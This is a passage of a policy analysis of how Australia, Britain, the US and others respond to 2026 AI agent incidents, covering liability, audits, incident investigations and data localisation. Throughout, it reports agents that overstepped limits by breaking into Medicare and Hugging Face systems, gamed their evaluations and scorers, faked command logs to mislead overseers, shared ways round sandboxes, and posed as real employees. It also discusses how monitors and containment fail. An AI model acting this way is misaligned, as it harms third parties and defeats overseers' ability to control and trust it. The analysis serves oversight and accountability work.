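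It is unclear whether limited use would have produced an earlier warning in 2026. OpenAI says it waited to finish its inquiry, which suggests a problem with its procedures more than a fear of being sued, although a company would be unlikely to admit to that fear. The protection would also apply only in Australia, so California's attorney general could still demand the same facts from OpenAI.

Parliament would also need to guard against late reports. Otherwise a company could hide an incident for months, report it the day before a newspaper published the story, and receive the same protection as a company that had reported within hours. Limiting the protection to reports made within a short period after discovery would solve most of this problem.

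### The "failure to prevent" offence

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

The incident is hard to prosecute because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who means to get into restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agent to enter Medicare's statistics service, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

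Other existing laws help little. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* lists possible consequences of an autonomous system accessing data without permission, including data-breach notices, a claim for serious invasion of privacy and a referral to the police. The notices and the privacy claim would apply only if private information were involved, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed any.

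The proposed "failure to prevent" offence avoids the question of intent. As the review describes it, prosecutors would have to show three things:

- the company is responsible for developing an AI model;
- the model engaged in harmful conduct;
- the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

Australia already has an offence of this type. Since 2024, a company has been criminally liable if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The AI proposal, at least as the review words it, would instead make the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence. Prosecutors would therefore normally have to prove that failure, using evidence held mostly by the company.

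The Medicare facts easily meet the first element of the offence. In its terms of reference, the government attributes the breach to a non-public OpenAI model. The offence applies to developing a model rather than selling it, so it would cover agents still in testing or internal use, which many product laws would not.

Whether the second element is met depends on what counts as harm. The agent broke into a government service and took non-public material. If unauthorised access counts as harm in itself, the element is met. But if the law requires financial loss, damage or injury, the case is weak, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor".

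Reasonable steps would be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which suggests that nobody was watching the agent closely. The agent had also tried and failed to get non-public data from another institute, a pattern that a decent monitor might have caught. In OpenAI's defence, the breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a court would have to judge the company's precautions by what developers knew in June. But if some of the 80-odd cases that California alleges happened before 19 June, prosecutors could argue that OpenAI already knew its agents might do this.

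A conviction on the known facts would therefore be possible but far from certain. The question is also hypothetical, because a new offence would almost certainly apply only to conduct after it took effect.

The offence also would not cover the delay in telling the government, for which the review criticises OpenAI. A company that took every reasonable precaution, suffered a breach anyway and then said nothing would not have committed this crime. The review separately suggests criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". These would suit that conduct better, but only once companies have a legal duty to report.

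The two less familiar Australian proposals could also conflict. A company that reports an incident promptly gives the government evidence that its model caused harm, which is one of the things prosecutors would need to prove. Limited use in its present form does not prevent a criminal investigation. Unless the drafters deal with both proposals together, a lawyer might well advise a developer to tell no one about an incident until it has checked whether it took reasonable steps, which is roughly how the Medicare delay arose.

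The effect on developers would depend largely on what counts as reasonable for a model that other people operate. If a business gave an agent its passwords, switched off the approval prompts and left it running over a weekend, and the agent then attacked someone, the company that developed the model would still meet the first element of the offence. It would need to be able to argue that it had built in sensible safeguards and that the customer had removed them. Developers of open-weight models could rarely stop customers from removing safeguards, so the offence might affect these developers most.

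### Britain's amendment to its cyber security bill

Britain's proposal is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 to update the security duties of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill predates all the incidents, but ministers and peers had begun to adapt it before October. Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that the government had broadened the test that determines which cyber incidents service providers must report. Ministers were also separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to the same report. UK Parliament's list of amendments shows that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed giving the AI Security Institute inspection and enforcement powers.

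Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written statement on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber risks and loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses and to share the lessons of incidents. He also said ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to keep the Institute's access to unreleased models. Access that ministers have to negotiate can be withdrawn, which is a fair argument for putting it into law.

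A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their own models. They could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

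The clause would apply to companies anywhere in the world with a connection to a British service. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. A developer in San Francisco with no British office could then have to let officials test its systems because a British electricity company had bought access to its model.

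Smith adds that this could extend to the developers of open-weight models. That would stretch the definition of a critical supplier considerably. The bill as introduced required such a supplier to provide goods or services directly to the regulated business, and a developer whose model anyone can download may have no dealings with that business. Unless the new clause loosens that test, the government will struggle to apply the clause to such developers.

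A power based on supply also fits the 2026 incidents poorly. The agent in the Medicare case was not working for Services Australia, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the exercise that led to the attack. A British regulator could still have had power over OpenAI because other essential services used its models. But the agents that caused the trouble were internal, and no essential service relied on them. The regulations made under the clause would have to specify whether an inspector whose authority comes from a company's commercial product may also examine its research systems.

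As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. If the same limits apply to AI developers, they would be slightly higher than the EU AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models and far higher than any maximum in the American state laws.

The government's accompanying commitments would limit international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This limit would not have stopped British officials from telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach if they had learned of it first.

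Smith objects mainly to the lack of scrutiny. The government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either house to examine it. Narayan had announced only a week earlier that ministers were thinking about such changes, without mentioning powers to inspect foreign companies. Clement-Jones's amendment had raised the idea of inspection with peers, but it was a separate proposal from another party.

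The objection is strong because ministers plan to fill in the details later, after consulting the industry, through secondary legislation that Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend. If members have one day to debate a broad power and cannot amend the rules made under it, they have little control over how ministers use it. The government's best reply is that the alternative was to wait for another bill, perhaps for years. Ministers could meet some of the criticism by publishing draft regulations early.

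Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding flaws in its own software, so it should not give developers a reason to release them elsewhere first. This argument is weaker against an inspection after an incident than against a test that a company must pass before release.

Even if the clause becomes law, it will impose no duties until the secondary legislation follows. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. The gaps include the lack of statutory powers to access models, of mandatory incident reporting, of a power to stop a dangerous system, and of enforceable containment for models in training or internal use. The last of these is closer to what went wrong in 2026 than anything in the amendment. Narayan's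 statement also promised a plan for how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm, but that plan would not bind developers.

### Three bills in the US Congress

Before the summer's incidents became public, the leading idea in Congress was to restrict state regulation of AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden, or pre-empted, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The stakes are high because states have passed the only American statutes written specifically for frontier AI incidents. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

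Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face attack, so the bill's sponsors must have written most of it before they knew the source. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which increase with the size of the developer and include model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

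Each state has its own office to notify, so supporters of a single national standard are right that there is duplication. But Congress could reduce it without abolishing the three state laws, which already allow for a federal reporting rule.

The incidents strengthened the opponents of pre-emption. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to the Senate's leaders. They cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In the same week, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

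In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. This is a commentator's reading of a leaked draft, but it is a useful warning that a federal law can also reduce the government's options.

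By early December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from June.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
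|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Evaluation | New regulator sets up evaluations | New regulator sets up evaluations | The same, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over models | Can block dangerous models | Must approve each advanced model before release | Can block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
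| Notable feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| State law | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain |

The FRONTIER Act initially took the most conventional approach to disclosure of the three. Its July version would have required developers to report incidents and publish information about their models, much as state laws do. The value of such a duty depends on how the law defines an incident. California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so a federal law that used the same definition would not have covered it either.

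Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator working inside a company would not have to wait for the company to decide that an event was reportable. But evaluators can only examine what they know about. OpenAI's own staff did not realise that their agents were attacking Hugging Face, and an official with the same dashboards might have missed it too.

The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would at least give the government's power a clearer basis than June's export-control order against Anthropic did.

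Requiring a licence to release a model would have done little to prevent the 2026 break-ins, because they happened before release or during internal use. OpenAI would never have applied for a licence for the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. More evaluation could also add to the danger, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, as were the models that escaped through Irregular's faulty set-up. If Congress makes such tests compulsory, it should also require developers and their contractors to keep the tests contained.

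The SAFE AI Act's liability rule addresses the break-ins more directly. It would make a developer responsible for its model's unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without showing that anyone meant to attack it. That would also give developers a financial reason to contain agents in testing, regardless of the reporting rules. Compensation might be small for intrusions like these, where the victims' main cost was probably investigating and securing their systems.

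The SAFE AI Act is also the least advanced of the three proposals. It is a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until the middle of 2028.

None of the bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. Trump could veto any of them. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Its sponsors would have to introduce it again, and could then define an incident in a way that covers what happened in 2026.

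## Audits, government testing and incident investigations

Many of these bills and promises depend on someone outside the company checking its work. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One basic pitfall is that people use the word "audit" for four different jobs.

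| Check | Standard applied | Access needed | Who usually pays | Who sees the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework review | The developer's own safety framework | Unredacted framework, internal records, staff | The developer | The developer, and anyone else the law or contract names | Weak promises that the developer keeps |
| Model evaluation | Thresholds for dangerous abilities or behaviour | The model, ideally without its filters, and its written reasoning | The developer, donors or a government | The developer first, then often the public in a summary | Behaviour that appears only outside the test |
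| Government inspection | The law | Whatever the statute lets officials demand | Taxpayers | The regulator, and the public if a case follows | Conduct the statute does not cover |
| Incident investigation | No pass mark, since the aim is to find causes | Logs, staff and ideally the model involved | The developer, donors or a government | Depends on the terms of access | Incidents nobody noticed, and questions outside the agreed scope |

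OpenAI's July test run shows how much the four kinds of check differ. A framework review would have compared the agents' isolation with what OpenAI promised in its published framework. ExploitGym, a model evaluation, measured how well the agents could hack. An EU inspector could have asked whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced the risks as the AI Act requires. Finding out why some 700 agents joined an attack required an investigation.

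### What the enacted laws require

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. The requirement starts in 2028 and is best suited to reviewing frameworks, since the auditor can check whether a redaction hides a broken commitment. But a company can comply easily if it commits to little in the first place.

California nearly adopted a similar rule. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. The final law, like New York's amended RAISE Act, requires large developers only to disclose to what extent they involved outside evaluators, so a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

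The EU Code of Practice goes further on model evaluation. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk. They can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find one. The promise is part of the process for putting a model on the market, so it would probably not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

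Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge its compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the interface customers use or by other means, including the source code, and fine a provider that refuses. Britain's proposed inspection powers and Australia's promised penalties for refusing independent checks are not yet law.

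None of these laws requires an independent investigation after an incident. The EU Code calls for a root cause analysis, but the developer writes it. GovAI recommends making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

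### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The closest thing to such an investigation so far happened because OpenAI agreed to it, not because a regulator ordered it. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 15 August, and they published their findings on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

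The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team could learn little from them about agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. It could also read the agents' unedited reasoning, and it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

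Some of the team's findings would never have appeared on a state's incident form. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks. They held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong route. They therefore broke into a company to learn how to beat this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

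To address these findings, OpenAI could separate its agents properly and remove the impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's creators estimate make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total.

The agreement limited the team to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the attack was part of a pattern, although METR had recommended investigating both in a proposal published the day before. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts more quickly. That is a reasonable defence of the limited scope if someone later answers the remaining questions.

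Nine days after METR published, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) described about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had shared answers and ways to get round their sandbox, and were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers believe OpenAI had already discovered the board.

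METR also could not run the research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR therefore could not re-run that model's transcripts with altered evidence, a method Anthropic used when it reassessed its own incidents.

Because there was so much data, METR used AI agents for much of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

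OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to describe the general terms of the work, and it stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the report's conclusions other than those METR noted. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stands by its conclusions, but it disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction.

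On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has. The Board can investigate a crash without the airline's consent, demand records, have the manufacturer help under its direction, and publish its own conclusions. Federal law also keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be candid. Only a legislature could give an AI investigator all of these powers and the same legal protection for its reports.

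### When an evaluator's own test goes wrong

Evaluators have caused incidents too. In October, the firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up (Neely 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They tried to inject commands into the site's database and posed as real Epoch employees, giving their names and positions. Trajectory then pointed the agents at a locally hosted copy, but they recognised it as a substitute, looked up the IP address of the real site and went back there twice. A gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave contributed to the problem.

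Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three separate events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory published its own account the same day. Epoch also proposed, as minimum standards, that evaluators get informed consent before a test, actively monitor it while it runs, and report on it fully afterwards.

Consent would have helped in this case, because by the second event Trajectory knew whose website its agents were attacking. It would not have helped at Irregular, where nobody knew there was anyone to ask. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name without realising it matched a real domain. They told the model where to find the simulated target inside their own network, and most runs stayed there, but in a handful the model tried to get into the real domain. Someone watching could have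 seen traffic leaving the simulation and stopped the run, so monitoring is probably the most valuable of Epoch's three standards.

Weak practice at one evaluator can affect several developers. The Record describes Irregular's role in incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But no single remedy would have prevented all of the summer's incidents. In *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, Robinson (2026) distinguishes failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark integrity, and argues that organisations should match their response to the type of failure.

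Government testers have had the same trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly during one agent's sustained activity in late July. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and planned to have METR review what had happened. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused tests.

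Neely argues that the two reports on the October events did more for evaluation standards than any bill before a parliament, because each organisation knew that the other would publish. The essay compares them to Lloyd's Register, which assessed ships for insurers, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. The comparison is useful, but insurers would lose money if an inspector passed a bad ship, whereas the developers and donors who support AI evaluators often would lose nothing if an evaluator missed a fault. Publicity also depends on the victim noticing the incident, which two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first account had not done.

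### Preserving logs and tracing agents

An investigator needs reliable records of what an agent did and a way to establish whose agent it was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes collecting activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. The agent's permissions may be as much the cause as the model. In another example, an agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Without the reasoning, an investigator might have taken this for an ordinary mistake.

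Agents had faked parts of the Hugging Face records by replacing part of the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. Some activity was missing because the agents' computing environments had been reset. The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, so the team had to reconstruct the times.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but could not rule it out. A copy made before they gained those rights would have removed that doubt.

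GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. On this evidence, the list should include the agent's instructions, the exact version of the model, its reasoning, and a timestamped record of every command. Developers should also record network traffic on a machine that the agent cannot reach, which would let investigators detect a faked command. They should keep the model available to investigators in a secure setting, because otherwise nobody outside the company can test an explanation of its behaviour.

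Tracing an agent from the outside is harder. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. Urlquery is a security service that visits a web address for its user and reports what it finds, so the visit appears to come from urlquery rather than the developer. The researchers, most of whom work at or with the non-profit lab Transluce, found three attempts to hack public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They could link at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents, but not all of it.

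A week later the group reported failed attacks on an American education database and on Canada's national archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws some of its evidence from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to send requests, and reports no sign that the agents obtained anything non-public. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes another set of searches, through historical newspapers, with the note "Model and operator unknown".

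Researchers sometimes have to rely on what agents call themselves, as with the German wiki. This is weak evidence on its own, because an agent can be wrong about who runs it and a person can pretend to be an agent.

GovAI also wants lawmakers to require more reliable attribution. A developer could, for example, sign each request from its agents with a cryptographic key and record which run sent it. A website owner could then identify the developer from the signature, and the developer could use its record to find the agent. Requests sent through a service like urlquery would lose the signature, so the developer would still need a record of its outgoing traffic to match against the service's logs.

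Investigators who have identified the model behind an incident may still need to find out who was running it. With open-weight models especially, they need to find the operator as well as the developer. Transluce found that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get round registration and bot checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency site during public benchmark runs, which anyone might have been conducting.

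### Can evaluators be independent?

OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes rules for placing evaluators inside companies. It states that frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, unfiltered communication with its board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

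The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard leaves large loopholes. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a developer's competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

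Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Better drafting could close most of these loopholes. The standard could require a gap of a year or two between working for a developer and evaluating it, ban job negotiations during an evaluation and make donors declare their holdings. Bak-Coleman's harder objection is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient with the company, and that AEF-1 cannot address this. METR's account of its own drafting supports the objection, even though METR took no fee. A legal right of access would help, because evaluators would no longer need an invitation.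 A regulator could also choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers.

### Skills, standards and secrets

Few people can do this work now. METR sent three investigators to OpenAI and needed help from nine of the company's researchers to understand the data. If governments required audits immediately, some companies might hire firms that could check paperwork but not an agent's logs. The EU Code also excuses companies from the outside test if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and a firm legal date should encourage more people to enter the field.

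The lack of an agreed standard is a deeper problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on behavioural tests only because training taught it to game them. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to check.

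Apollo Research, a lab that studies deception by AI models, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would address the concern in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) about how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results.

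Auditors could already check some claims by testing them. If a developer says that its test machines cannot reach the internet, an auditor can try to reach it from one of them. If it says that a monitor catches agents that tamper with their logs, the auditor can plant examples of tampering. A claim that a model will never deceive its developer is much harder to test. Lawmakers could therefore require audits now, with a clear pass or fail, of monitoring and of containment, which failed in many of the 2026 tests. They could treat findings about a model's wider tendencies as evidence that experts may dispute.

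Developers have reason to worry that an evaluator with a senior employee's access might see unpatched flaws, training methods and customers' data. METR's work suggests that a company can control much of this risk by keeping the evidence on its premises. METR's team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while the public saw only a few dozen short passages.

But some restrictions go further than secrecy justifies. The Forum's letter accepts redactions that are temporary and protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to remove anything non-public was much broader. A law could adopt the Forum's categories and let a regulator settle disputes over what fits them.

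### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City had already tried compulsory audits on a much simpler question. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

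For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits (4.6 per cent of the sample) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3 per cent).

Those percentages cannot be read as compliance rates, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. The researchers called this "null compliance". *Auditing Work* (2024), a separate study by Groves and colleagues based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law had not clearly defined the tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor, and that auditors had trouble getting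 data.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

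Illinois has avoided the problem of employers deciding whether the law covers them, because its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, which officials can establish more easily than how far a manager relied on software. But complaints are likely to be scarce there too, because a company may not know that an agent has been inside its systems, just as job applicants seldom know that a program rejected them. Illinois officials will therefore have to check for themselves whether developers have hired auditors and what those auditors found.

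## Rules that tie data, processing or companies to a territory

Audits and investigations are easier when the developer's staff and records are within a government's reach. Illinois can sue a Californian company in an American court, but an Australian or South Korean regulator may have to deal with a company whose computers, logs and lawyers are all abroad. Localisation rules are one way to address this problem. The term covers five requirements. A company can meet some with a contract, but others need a data centre.

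### What each requirement makes a company build

Suppose a woman in Seoul asks an agent to find the electricity bill in her email and pay it. The developer stores a digital key that gives the agent access to her email and bank accounts. The agent fetches her messages and sends the text to a computer that runs the model and may be in another country. The developer keeps a log of what the agent read and did.

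| Requirement | What the company must build or buy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Store data locally | A database and backups in South Korea for her account keys, messages and logs | China's rule for operators of critical infrastructure |
| Meet conditions before sending data abroad | Contracts with foreign recipients, consent screens, and a way to stop the transfer if she refuses | EU and South Korean data-protection law |
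| Run the model locally | AI chips in the country, a secure copy of the model's weights and people to operate both | The Australian defence department's preference for its own systems |
| Have a local legal representative | A contract with a law firm, or a subsidiary that takes on the role | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Exclude foreign models | A replacement model, tests of it, and a list of the models inside each product | The US House chairs' proposal for federal contractors |

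A rule that data must be stored in South Korea is fairly easy to satisfy if the company may process a copy elsewhere, but much stricter if the data may not leave the country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, counted 100 localisation measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad (OECD, *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*).

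A complete ban on sending personal data abroad would prevent agents from doing some tasks. If a user asks for a hotel room in Lisbon, the agent has to send their name and dates to Portugal, even if the model runs in Seoul. Running the model in many countries also means protecting more copies of its weights from theft.

A model's country of origin is separate from the location of the data, though people often confuse the two. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. It runs them on infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional report. A rule on where data is stored would not affect this arrangement, but a ban on Chinese models would end it. The chatbot app of DeepSeek,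 another Chinese company, used a Chinese model and also stored data in China.

### Did the agent incidents lead to localisation?

No government appears to have adopted or proposed a localisation rule because an AI agent broke into a computer system. Several governments have argued in 2026 for more domestic AI, but mainly for other reasons.

Australia comes closest. On 18 September, six days before the government published the terms of its Medicare review, federal agencies told a parliamentary inquiry that frontier developers should be able to train models in Australia. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, said the agency's access to the best models relied entirely on a digital connection with the United States. She also complained that the agency learned of agents escaping largely from the media and voluntary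 conversations, so the incidents were part of the argument for training models in Australia.

But the agencies wanted to attract developers rather than compel them. They said the main obstacle was Australian copyright law, which prevents companies from training on Australian content in Australia. The defence department did say it wanted its computing, data and decisions to be in Australia, because someone abroad could turn a foreign system off, but that is a condition on its own purchases.

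The PM&C review also calls for "secure, centralised data environments", but this concerns the government's own systems and does not cover where OpenAI must keep its data. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions possible stricter oversight of data centres, which would regulate existing centres in Australia without requiring anyone to use them.

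In South Korea, people worried about losing access to foreign AI models. The US order against Anthropic in June led to calls for home-grown models (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). Ha Jung-woo, a senior government adviser on AI, said in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

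South Korea's network separation rules keep banks' internal systems apart from outside networks, which also makes it harder for banks to use AI for defence. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the authorities were considering easing the rules for that reason after a wave of AI-assisted attacks on banks.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

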